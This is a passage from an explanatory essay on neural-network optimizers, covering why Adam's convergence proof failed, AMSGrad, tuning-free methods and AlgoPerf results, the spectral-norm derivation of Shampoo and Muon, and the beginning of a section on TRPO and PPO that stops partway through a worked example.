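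Adam's convergence proof relied on the false assumption that the effective learning rate, α/√v, never rises. This is true of AdaGrad, whose sum of squared gradients can only grow. Adam replaces that sum, which was derived from theory, with RMSProp's heuristic moving average, so its effective learning rate rises whenever a large gradient fades from the average.

A β₂ of 0.1 is far from what people use, and the last column shows that Adam solves this particular problem with the recommended value. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, Adam fails on some convex problem. They demonstrated this for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 with a problem whose slope is 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. The slopes nearly cancel over each cycle, and Adam again ended at the worst point.

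Heilman and Mohanty removed the remaining restriction on β₁ and β₂. They kept the three-step cycle and chose *C* only slightly above 2, so that no slope is larger than 3. AdamW also fails on this construction, as does Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out each weight matrix's update across directions.

### Why the repaired method did not take over

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest *v* seen so far instead of the current one. In the example with *C* = 3, it divides every slope by about 2.86. The moves are −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, so *x* moves toward the right answer.

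In a preliminary study, AMSGrad matched or beat Adam on logistic regression and two small image networks, with the step size and β₂ tuned for both methods. Later results suggest that the repair makes little difference on ordinary problems. The benchmark *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) includes AdaBound, which keeps Adam's effective learning rate within limits, and AMSBound, which adds AMSGrad's maximum to AdaBound. In one set of results on eight test problems, the average scores of AdaBound and AMSBound never differed by more than 0.3, whether measured as loss or percentage accuracy.

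AMSGrad also has a drawback. Its maximum never falls, so one unusually large gradient early in training can shorten a weight's steps for the rest of the run.

AMSGrad's convergence proof also contained an error. Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that it treated settings that change over time as if they were equal, as Adam's proof had, and they supplied a corrected proof. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives simple non-convex cases in which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum.

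Theorists did use AMSGrad. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) describes it as widely used for understanding why adaptive methods succeed. But Heilman and Mohanty observe that people training networks mostly stayed with Adam.

Some later texts still treated the false theorem as true. *Adam Accumulation to Reduce Memory Footprints of both Activations and Gradients* (2023) follows Adam's original proof to argue that a memory-saving variant has "the same" regret bound. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) still give Adam's regret as proportional to √*T*.

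### Later proofs that Adam converges

Other theorists left Adam unchanged and looked for conditions under which it does converge. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) proves that Adam converges to a point where the gradient is zero, given suitable settings, a smooth loss and bounded gradients. The loss doesn't have to be convex.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain how such proofs can coexist with the counterexamples. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas practitioners choose the settings for a given problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for data divided into *n* batches, Adam converges when β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that rises with *n*. If the batches' gradients still differ at the solution, Adam reaches only its neighborhood.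 When β₂ is too small, Adam diverges to infinity on some problems. Heilman and Mohanty found gaps in the proof of divergence, which they consider fixable.

The threshold differs from 1 by an amount proportional to 1/*n*⁵, where *n* is the number of batches. With 1,000 batches, 1/*n*⁵ is 10⁻¹⁵, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual setting of 0.999 unless the constant of proportionality is enormous. This makes the theorem nearly useless as a guarantee for real training runs, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the threshold is tight.

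Its qualitative prediction, that smaller batches should require a larger β₂ because they mean a larger *n*, has been more accurate. Zhang and colleagues collect several experiments on language models that agree with it. In one, with a model of 1.2 billion weights, the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. They also found the same danger zone when they tested 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two image datasets. Error was about 1.4 times higher when both were small, whereas a large β₂ worked with almost any β₁.

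The open language-model project Marin uses a related rule of thumb: when the batch size changes, raise β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64, for example, changes β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.994. Reddi and colleagues had already noted that their counterexample showed why a large β₂ is advisable. Studying how the proof failed has therefore produced more practical advice than the original theorem did.

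### Does Adam find worse solutions?

Other critics accepted that Adam reduces the training loss but questioned how well the resulting network performs on new data. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a classification problem that gradient descent solves perfectly, while AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam do little better than guessing on new examples. They also trained networks for image and language tasks and found SGD generalized better, even where the adaptive methods had a lower training loss. The group, which included Ben Recht of the alchemy dispute, advised practitioners to reconsider using adaptive methods.

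The constructed problem is still valid, but the experimental finding does not hold in general. When Choi and colleagues reran the image-classification comparison with wider tuning, the difference in test error disappeared. The concern also matters less for large language models, which typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so training and test loss have less chance to diverge.

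### Learning rates from theory

Even if convergence theory did little to predict Adam's success, it may still produce better optimizers. Methods that try to remove the need to tune the learning rate are a good test of this.

For a convex loss whose gradients are never larger than *G*, the best constant learning rate over *K* steps is D/(G√K), where D is again the distance from the start to the solution. With D = 10, G = 2 and 10,000 steps, that rate is 0.05. AdaGrad in effect estimates *G* from the gradients, but D remains unknown.

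D-Adaptation uses convexity to estimate D, the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. If a single weight has moved 5 units and the loss still slopes downward ahead of it, the minimum of a convex loss must be at least 5 units from the start. D-Adaptation applies this reasoning to many weights and raises its estimate as evidence of a larger distance accumulates. Prodigy refines the estimate and works better with Adam. Mechanic uses online learning theory to scale another optimizer's steps. Under the theory's assumptions, it is guaranteed to do no worse than that optimizer.

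*How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet et al., 2025) tested these and similar methods on AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a training method takes to reach a target on each of eight tasks, such as image classification, speech recognition and translation. Every method had to use the same configuration for all eight.

With their published defaults and no learning-rate schedule, only one of the learning-rate-free methods reached a target, and only on one task. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better values of the remaining settings, such as weight decay and momentum, trying 200 combinations for each method and schedule length. Prodigy and Mechanic then reached four or five targets, but still ranked slightly behind AdamW and NAdamW, a close variant of Adam with a different form of momentum.

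AdamW and NAdamW had the same number of trials as Prodigy and Mechanic, even though their search also had to find a learning rate. Prodigy and Mechanic showed no detectable advantage from having one setting fewer to search, although in principle it should have helped. They also still needed a schedule that lowers the learning rate toward the end of training, so someone has to decide in advance how long training will last. The search used the same eight tasks as the final comparison, so it doesn't show how well any of the chosen settings would carry over to new tasks.

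Schedule-Free AdamW attacks the schedule instead. Convergence theorems often concern the average of all the weights visited during training, while practitioners keep the last weights and lower the learning rate to settle them. If a weight bounces between 2.5 and 3.5 around a best value of 3, a lower learning rate shrinks the bounces, but averaging also gives 3. Aaron Defazio and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2024. Their method keeps a fast-moving sequence *z*, which takes the optimizer's steps, and its running average *x*, which becomes the trained network. It computes gradients at a blend of the two:

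y = (1 − β)x + βz

The end of training doesn't have to be fixed in advance, because *x* is usable at any time, but the learning rate still has to be tuned.

### The AlgoPerf competitions

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. The competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. In the first of two tracks, the organizers ran each method with five configurations per task, drawn from a range its developers had chosen, and counted only the fastest. They repeated this five times and took the median.

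Distributed Shampoo won this track. It multiplies gradients by matrices instead of scaling each weight's gradient separately, and it trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned NAdamW. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry, so it won by being reliable. The 28% is approximate because the calculation counts a missed target as reached at the time limit.

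In the other track, each method had to work without outside tuning, and Schedule-Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. AdamG, another method meant to need no tuning, reached no targets. In the first track, an entry that combined Schedule-Free with Prodigy reached only two of eight targets. A foundation in convergence theory evidently didn't distinguish the entries that did well from those that did poorly.

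*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round, which covers only the track without outside tuning. The round added a language-modeling task and compared 13 submissions. A corrected version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of nine tasks. The same algorithm implemented in a different software framework ranked lower and reached the target on a different set of tasks.

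The runner-up was effectively AdamW, though its developers hadn't intended that. They had submitted AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradients, but had set that average to phase in over 500,000 steps. The tasks lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the slower average was barely used. A version that did use it came twelfth.

Muon came sixth, but it often narrowly missed its targets, and a near miss scores nothing under the rules. When the organizers relaxed every target by 12%, Muon rose to first. But relaxing targets by the same percentage helps much more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, the NAdamW baseline needed about 5% of its original time on predicting advertisement clicks but 75% on language modeling.

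The organizers also ran 100 configurations of each of four methods and compared the configuration that did best across all tasks with the best one for each task. The scores are average speeds relative to the time limit, so a score of 2 means reaching the target in about half the time allowed. They include some extrapolated results for runs that ended before reaching the target.

| Method | One configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
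|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

DiLoCo, which wraps AdamW in a second, slower optimizer, never had the highest score but almost never failed badly. Only 1% of its configurations scored 0.2 or less, compared with about 70% for NAdamW and Muon. Muon is the best of the four for someone who can tune each task separately, and NAdamW is slightly better for someone who can't. Many people train a network only a few times and want settings that work without a search, which is another reason, unrelated to convergence, that Adam has persisted.

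### Do the assumptions of the proofs hold?

Tran and colleagues tested the theory more directly by measuring the quantities that convergence proofs depend on. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, and they trained the language models BERT and GPT-2. In every case they used both AdamW and SGD with momentum, and tuned the learning rate for each.

Proofs for convex losses rely on an inequality: the improvement in loss from the current weights to the final ones is never larger than the improvement predicted by extending the current slope in a straight line. The ratio of predicted to actual improvement, totaled over training, is therefore at least 1. A ratio of 0.1 would still allow the usual argument, with a bound ten times weaker.

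On CIFAR-10 the ratio was above 1 for AdamW and above 0.5 for SGD. On BERT it was between 0.1 and 1. On ImageNet and GPT-2 it was negative, which means that, on balance, the slopes during training pointed away from where training ended up. A proof that relies on this inequality can't explain why those runs succeeded.

Convergence proofs for non-convex problems usually assume smoothness, meaning that the gradient changes only gradually as the weights move. They use this assumption to show that each small step lowers the loss. If this reasoning held for neural networks, the slope at the new weights, measured along the direction of the step, should still be negative on average. It was positive in almost every neural network experiment. The one exception was GPT-2 on a particular dataset, and shuffling that dataset made the slope positive there too.

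Training can make progress anyway, as a loss of *x*² shows. Starting at *x* = 1 with a learning rate of 0.95, gradient descent steps past the minimum to *x* = −0.9. The loss falls from 1 to 0.81, even though moving further in the same direction would now increase it. Tran and colleagues suggest that optimizers bounce between the walls of a narrow ravine in a similar way, while the standard proofs describe a smooth descent.

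They also tested a newer theory that doesn't assume smoothness. In this theory, each step is multiplied by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The slope at the new weights then predicts the average change in loss exactly. On GPT-2, the prediction closely matched the measured change. This result is more modest than a convergence theorem, but it holds for the kind of network people train in practice.

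AdamW trained networks successfully whether or not the convex inequality held, so a proof that depends on it could not have predicted where AdamW would work. The failure of Adam's proof gave a useful warning about small β₂ but did not otherwise predict trouble in practice. Convex theory was more successful as a source of ideas. The per-weight scaling that Adam inherited from AdaGrad and the averaging in Schedule-Free AdamW came from it, but so did D-Adaptation and its successors, and only experiments showed which of these ideas would work in neural networks.

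## Do Shampoo and Muon work for the reasons their derivations give?

Shampoo and the optimizers that followed it treat a layer's weights as a matrix, unlike AdaGrad and Adam. The best known of them, Muon, has begun to replace AdamW for training large language models. Shampoo and Muon share a derivation, and researchers have tested how much of the two optimizers' success the derivation explains.

### From AdaGrad to Shampoo and SOAP

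The regret bound behind AdaGrad also applies to a full-matrix version of the method, which divides the gradient by the square root of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer proposed Shampoo in 2018 to avoid storing such a matrix. Shampoo uses two much smaller matrices per layer and has its own regret bound for convex losses.

Let *G* be a layer's gradient, arranged like its weights, with one row per output and one column per input. Shampoo computes two preconditioners, *L* and *R*, and multiplies the gradient by one on each side:

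*L* = sum of *GG*ᵀ over all steps so far

*R* = sum of *G*ᵀ*G* over all steps so far

new weights = old weights − η *L*^(−1/4) *G* *R*^(−1/4)

*L* tracks how the gradients for different outputs vary together, and *R* does the same for inputs. In a layer with a single weight, both equal the sum of squared gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse fourth root of each is the same as dividing it by the square root of that sum, so the update is AdaGrad's.

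The version of Shampoo people run is less principled than the original. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) points out that practitioners usually replace the sums with moving averages, the same heuristic change that turned AdaGrad into RMSProp. They also recompute the roots only occasionally, and some take the length of each layer's step from another optimizer. The original regret bound covers none of these changes, though Shampoo won an AlgoPerf track with them.

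SOAP, by Vyas and colleagues, combines Shampoo with Adam. It uses *L* and *R* only to choose new axes for the gradient. It rotates the gradient to those axes, applies Adam's scaling to each entry, and rotates the result back.

### How Muon changes a gradient

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, introduced Muon in October 2024 while trying to set speed records for training small networks. The name stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz". At each step, Muon updates a running total of past gradients, orthogonalizes it, and moves the weights:

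*M* = μ × old *M* + *G*

*O* = *M* after orthogonalization

new weights = old weights − η*O*

To see what orthogonalization does, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and *M* has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Multiplying *M* by the input (1, 1) gives (10, 10), which is ten times as long as the input. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), which is a tenth as long. These two factors, 10 and 0.1, are the singular values of *M*. Every matrix has singular values, each with an input direction and an output direction.

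Gradient descent would change the layer's response to (1, 1) a hundred times as much as its response to (1, −1). Adam's first step would move all four weights by the same amount, because all four gradient entries are positive, so it wouldn't change the response to (1, −1) at all. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but sets both singular values to 1. The result has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the step changes both responses equally.

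Computing the singular values directly is too slow to do at every step. Newton–Schulz iteration gets nearly the same result with matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. It first divides *M* by its overall size, which turns 10 and 0.1 into about 1 and 0.01. Then it repeats

*X* → 1.5*X* − 0.5*XX*ᵀ*X*

Each repetition replaces every singular value *x* with 1.5*x* − 0.5*x*³. The larger one stays near 1, while the smaller one grows by about half each time at first and passes 0.98 on the thirteenth.

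Jordan wanted something faster and tuned a polynomial with an extra term, 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵, which Muon applies only five times. In the example, the smaller singular value goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The larger one also ends at about 0.70. The singular values never settle at 1, but Jordan found that values between 0.7 and 1.3 did not harm training.

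Muon's extra arithmetic is a small fraction of the whole training step, at most about five times the layer's width divided by the number of tokens in the batch. That limit is 0.7% for the speed-record network and 0.5% for a model the size of Llama 405B, with the batch size its developers reported. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW, because it keeps one running total per weight instead of two.

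### The spectral-norm derivation

The natural gradient comes from limiting how much a step may change the network's predictions. The same argument gives Muon's update if the limit is instead on the step's spectral norm, its largest singular value. A step with spectral norm η can change a layer's output by at most η times the length of the layer's input.

A small step changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all weights, of gradient times change. Write the gradient as

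*G* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, each *v* is an input direction of length 1, and each *u* is an output direction of length 1. The change in loss is then

σ₁(*u*₁ᵀΔ*v*₁) + σ₂(*u*₂ᵀΔ*v*₂) + …

Since Δ can't stretch any *v* by more than η, each bracket is between −η and η. The loss falls fastest when every bracket equals −η, and the step that achieves this is

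Δ = −η(*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …)

This is the gradient with all its singular values replaced by 1, times −η. The same limit applies in every singular direction, whether the gradient's singular value there is large or small, so the best step goes up to the limit in all of them.

Bernstein and Newhouse show that several familiar optimizers fit this pattern when their running averages are turned off. The table shows the result of applying three limits to the two-by-two example, with η = 1.

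| Limit on the step | Singular values of the best step | Related optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the sum of squared entries | 1 and 0.01 | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | 2 and 0 | Adam |
| Largest singular value | 1 and 1 | Shampoo, Muon |

Without accumulation, Shampoo computes *L* and *R* from the current gradient alone, and both have the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01. The inverse fourth roots of these are about 0.32 and 3.2. Multiplying by them on both sides turns the gradient's singular values, 10 and 0.1, into 1, so the update is the same as Muon's without momentum.

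The derivation predicts only a small benefit in the two-by-two case. To first order, Muon's step lowers the loss by 10.1η, and a plain gradient step of the same spectral norm lowers it by 10.001η. If the layer's gradient instead had one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1, the reductions would be about 110η and 11η. The predicted benefit therefore depends on the gradient having many weak directions. Jordan reports that SGD and Adam updates in language models tend to be dominated by a few directions, and speculates that the weak directions matter for learning.

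It remains to explain why anyone should limit the spectral norm instead of something else. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that, for a single linear layer with squared error and inputs of a standard size,

loss after the step ≤ loss before + first-order change + ½ (*d*ᵢₙ/*d*ₒᵤₜ) × (spectral norm of the step)²

where *d*ᵢₙ and *d*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Choosing the step that minimizes the right-hand side gives the orthogonalized gradient. This requires neither a convex loss nor an estimate of curvature, but they acknowledge that extending the bound to real networks takes more advanced tools. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) presents a popular version of the argument: Adam ignores the matrix structure and so can take only very small steps before training becomes unstable.

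### Where Muon departs from its derivation

Minimizing that bound gives a direction and a length for the step, and the length is proportional to the sum of the gradient's singular values. Muon drops this factor, so its steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks. Crawshaw (2026), in lecture slides, lists this as one of three awkward points in the usual derivation. The others are that the derivation covers one matrix while a network has many, and that Muon runs alongside Adam with a separate learning rate. Replacing the penalty on the step with a hard limit, as above, removes the first problem, but the length then has to be tuned.

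The theory partly predicts Adam's role. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) argue that each layer's limit should depend on what the layer does. An embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, receives inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The best step for such a layer rescales each column separately and doesn't orthogonalize. Jordan found that the embedding layer does better with AdamW than with Muon. But so does the output layer, and Jordan notes that the theory doesn't seem to predict this.

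The derivation concerns a single gradient, so it doesn't include momentum either. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that running averages smooth out the noise between batches, but they call the averages' precise role an open problem. Jordan found momentum necessary for the best results. The speed-record code reproduced in *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) also adds separate schedules for the learning rate and momentum.

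The theory also specifies how step sizes should differ between layers, by multiplying each layer's orthogonalized gradient by √(*d*ₒᵤₜ/*d*ᵢₙ). Jordan's code used the same factor but never let it fall below 1. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, chose a factor that makes Muon's typical change per weight match AdamW's. PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, now includes Muon with all three rules and uses Jordan's by default.

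| Layer | Theory | Jordan | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs, 4,000 outputs | 2 | 2 | 12.6 |
| 4,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 0.5 | 1 | 12.6 |

Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the overall size of these numbers but not for the ratio between the rows, which is 4 for the theory, 2 for Jordan and 1 for Moonshot. Muon trains networks well with any of these ratios, so this part of the derivation can't be essential to its success.

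### What came before the speed records

The main idea is much older than Muon. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues derived steepest descent under the spectral norm and used it to train small networks substantially faster. Their method had no momentum and computed singular values with a randomized algorithm. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed an optimizer that orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results. In their best experimental setup, it performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum. Muon averages the gradients before orthogonalizing, which Jordan found works better.

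*Old Optimizer, New Norm* appeared in September 2024. It links Shampoo to the spectral norm and, in an appendix, proposes using Newton–Schulz iteration to compute the update. Jordan described Muon on October 4. On October 15, Muon improved training speed by 35% and set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

Bernstein and Newhouse wrote that they had communicated the method to Jordan through *Old Optimizer, New Norm*. Jordan confirms that they sent him the paper, and adds that Bernstein had been posting about steepest descent under the spectral norm for months before Muon. Bernstein also pointed out that the coefficients of Jordan's first polynomial could be tuned further.

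*Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, which gives rules for different kinds of layers, came out later that October, after the record. Bernstein's essay *Deriving Muon*, which PyTorch cites for the theoretical scaling rule, came later still. The core of the derivation came first, though someone who knows only that essay could easily think the whole derivation was post hoc.

On one of the two readings this history supports, Muon is applied theory, and the theory deserves the credit. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* takes this view in its published abstract, which says "our methods were used in the Muon optimizer". Theoretical work had identified both the operation and a fast way to compute it before anyone set a record with them.

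On the other reading, Muon succeeded because of trial and error, since the derivation had been available for nine years without changing how people trained networks. Jordan and other contributors found by experiment where to put the momentum, how inaccurate the orthogonalization could be, and which layers to leave to AdamW. Their experiments also showed that the three matrices in each attention layer should be orthogonalized separately. Jordan suggests that "it just is" would be a valid answer to why orthogonalizing helps.

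Neither reading is complete, but theory contributed more to Muon than to Adam. Muon is also a good example of Huszár's standard for post hoc derivations. The spectral-norm account of Shampoo came six years after Shampoo, so it played no part in that optimizer's design, but it did help produce Muon.

### Does following the spectral direction explain the gain?

If Muon works because it takes the steepest step under the spectral norm, optimizers that follow this direction more exactly should do better. Frans (2025) tested this in *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* by training the same network on the same data with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and two momentum settings separately for each one.

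Muon followed the spectral direction most closely, with almost all the singular values of its updates close to 1. The spread was around 2 to 3 for SOAP and around 12 for Adam. But SOAP made the most progress per step, and it kept its lead over Muon when the settings changed, so how closely an optimizer follows the spectral direction can't fully explain how well it performs.

Frans attributes much of the difference to variance adaptation, which makes steps smaller where the gradient is noisy. Adam's scaling does this. When Adam's two running averages have the same length, its step for one weight is

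sign of the average gradient × 1/√(1 + variance/average²)

If a weight's gradient is always 1, the step has size 1. If the gradient averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 3, the step has size 0.32. An optimizer that uses only the sign takes a step of size 1 in both cases. Muon is a sign method in this sense, because it sets every singular value to 1 no matter how noisy that direction is.

The experiment compared three pairs of optimizers that differ mainly in whether they use variance adaptation. Signum uses the sign of the average gradient, and Adam adds variance adaptation. SPlus and SOAP differ in the same way, but both first rotate the gradient. AdaMuon adds variance adaptation to Muon's output. The adaptive version performed better in every pair. AdaMuon's gain over Muon was almost as large as Muon's gain over Adam, so Frans concludes that variance adaptation is roughly as important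 as orthogonalization.

This is a problem for the spectral-norm derivation, which shows that Shampoo and Muon are the same method by turning off the running averages that make variance adaptation possible. The older approach that leads from AdaGrad to Shampoo keeps these averages, so in this respect it describes the better optimizers more accurately. Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun have also switched to NorMuon, an adaptive version of Muon.

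Orthogonalization could still be important despite this result. Frans notes that comparing Muon with Adam understates the value of orthogonalization, because Adam has variance adaptation and Muon doesn't. It is fairer to compare Muon with Signum, and AdaMuon with Adam. In these experiments, Shampoo, SOAP, Muon and their relatives all beat Adam by around 30%, and the choice among them made a further difference of only 5% to 10%. This fits a weaker version of the theory, in which evening out the singular values helps but making them exactly equal brings no further benefit.

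### Rival explanations

Several lines of work from 2026 try to separate what Muon does from what its derivation says it should do. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) treats Muon as one end of a scale, replacing each singular value σ with σᵖ. Setting *p* = 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and *p* = 0 sets every singular value to 1, which gives Muon. With *p* = ½, the singular values 10 and 0.1 become 3.2 and 0.32, and with *p* = ¼ they become 1.8 and 0.56. The paper applies each version both to momentum and to Adam's scaled gradients. This design suits the question because it varies the evening-out of singular values and the variance adaptation independently.

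Another explanation is that Muon is an incomplete form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. In this view, the missing part is a correction for how a layer's inputs vary together, which K-FAC represents with the matrix *A*. An optimizer called Newton–Muon adds this correction. On an early version of the NanoGPT speedrun, it reached the target in 6% fewer steps and about 4% less time than Muon. The gain is modest, but it is consistent with Benzing's finding that most of K-FAC's benefit comes from *A*.

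The most radical suggestion is that the geometry doesn't matter at all. Backlist (2026), a daily selection of posts from X, included a summary of work on Kaon, an optimizer that reportedly matches Muon without depending on any particular geometry. The proposed explanation is that Muon's best step size stays stable during training, so a single learning rate works throughout. If so, the spectral norm would be one of many ways to get well-behaved steps. But a one-paragraph summary is thin evidence, and the post includes a call for a test in an optimizer speedrun.

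These explanations are partly compatible. Muon could benefit from strengthening weak directions, approximating curvature and taking steps of a predictable size, all at once. The experiments so far are better at ruling out single causes than at measuring how much each of several causes contributes.

### Speed under equal tuning

The fastest optimizers in the comparison by Wen and colleagues were all matrix-based. In the largest models they were only 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but in models of up to about half a billion weights, Muon, SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, were all about 1.3 times as fast, though their update rules are quite different. Optimizers that scale each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. This again suggests that whether an optimizer uses the matrix structure matters more than exactly how it does so.

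The ranking among the matrix-based methods depended on the amount of data. The Chinchilla ratio, a common rule of thumb, is about 20 training tokens per weight. Muon was best near that ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it with eight times as much data. Developers often train small models well past the ratio to improve their performance, so the second case matters in practice.

The figure of 1.1 has two limitations. It compares how many tokens each optimizer needs, not how long training takes, though Wen and colleagues put the extra time per step at under 10% with good code. They also chose settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models by extrapolating trends in the best settings for smaller models, so some of the decline could reflect errors in the extrapolation. Still, the advantage was already shrinking at smaller sizes, which the spectral-norm derivation doesn't predict.

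Muon did less well in a benchmark that Semenov and colleagues published the same year. AdEMAMix and Mars, two relatives of Adam that reduce gradient noise, both outperformed it. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which favors methods that average the noise away. This is also consistent with Frans's result, since Muon has no variance adaptation.

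Semenov and colleagues also trained models of 720 million weights with batches of a million tokens, where this explanation doesn't apply. Wen and colleagues point out that these runs used learning rates carried over from smaller models, several times lower than the best ones in their own tests, and that they themselves tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's embedding layers. They are a party to the disagreement and describe their investigation as initial, but it is convincing on the broader point that two careful groups can tune for months and still rank the same optimizers differently, because their hardware differs and leads them to use different batch sizes.

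Moonshot made the largest claim for Muon in 2025, reporting that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW. According to Wen and colleagues, that comparison used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and covered only the Chinchilla ratio. Moonshot's scaling rule makes it convenient to reuse AdamW's settings for Muon, but using the same settings doesn't mean that both optimizers are equally well tuned.

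Jordan proposes competitions as a different solution to the tuning problem. Each Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who could tune AdamW to be as efficient per step could set a new NanoGPT record by switching back. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, and all of them kept Muon. In the code's documentation, *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims that Muon improves sample efficiency by more than 30% for less than 3% extra time. A comparison at 1.5 billion weights supports a gain of that size, since Muon matched the performance of GPT-2 XL in 10 hours and AdamW took 13.3.

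The competition gets rivals to tune the baseline, which probably makes it more reliable than a comparison in which an optimizer's inventor tunes both sides. But it shows only that Muon wins on small models with short training runs. It may also have acquired the bias that Rahimi and Recht described, this time in Muon's favor. After a dozen records, competitors have adjusted the rest of the code to suit Muon, so anyone switching back to AdamW would first have to undo some of those adjustments.

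### Muon in large models

In 2025 Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model whose developers had switched to one of the new optimizers. That model was Moonshot's Kimi K2, trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip. By 2026 the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were also using Muon. DeepSeek had trained its previous model, DeepSeek-V3, with AdamW. *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes Muon as becoming the optimizer of choice for large models.

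Adoption at this scale shows that Muon works for models with more than 20 billion weights and a trillion tokens of data, which Jordan had left as an open question in 2024. It doesn't show how much faster Muon is than AdamW at that size, because a company that trains its largest model once with Muon has no equally tuned AdamW run to compare it with. The speedup could be near the 1.1 times that Wen and colleagues measured and still be worth having, since it would save about a tenth of the cost of a very large training run. Developers also value Muon for more stable training and for settings that carry over better from small models to large ones, which speed comparisons don't measure.

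*Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that the time for each Muon step grows rapidly with model size, because the number of operations in the orthogonalization rises with the cube of a matrix's dimensions. It proposes a faster algorithm for current graphics processors.

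## Did PPO replace TRPO because a heuristic beat a theory?

In reinforcement learning, a bad update can do lasting damage because the policy collects its own training data. A worse policy visits less useful situations, so the next batch of data may not help it recover. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) came from a theorem about how far a policy can change without getting worse. Two years later, its lead author, John Schulman, and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which replaces TRPO's constraint with a heuristic clipping rule and has become much more popular. Later experiments suggest that most of PPO's early lead came from something other than clipping.

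### The theorem behind TRPO

A policy's performance, η, is its expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps in the future multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is slightly below 1, often 0.99. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state, or situation. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford used the old policy's advantages to express the performance of a new policy:

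η(new) = η(old) + expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path

To see why, let a state's value be the old policy's expected future reward from that state. An action's advantage is its reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When we add up the advantages along a path taken by the new policy, the values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving the new policy's total reward minus the value of the starting state. That starting value is the old policy's performance.

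The identity is exact, but using it to choose a new policy requires knowing which states that policy will visit. The surrogate objective, *L*, avoids this by using the states the old policy visited and the actions the new policy would take in them. It is accurate for small changes to the policy but can be badly wrong for large ones.

Suppose a driver passes two junctions and takes the fast road at each with probability *p*. Taking it once gives a reward of 1, taking it twice empties the tank and gives −1, and never taking it gives 0. The old policy has *p* = 0.2.

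| New *p* | Surrogate objective | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.92 | −1 |

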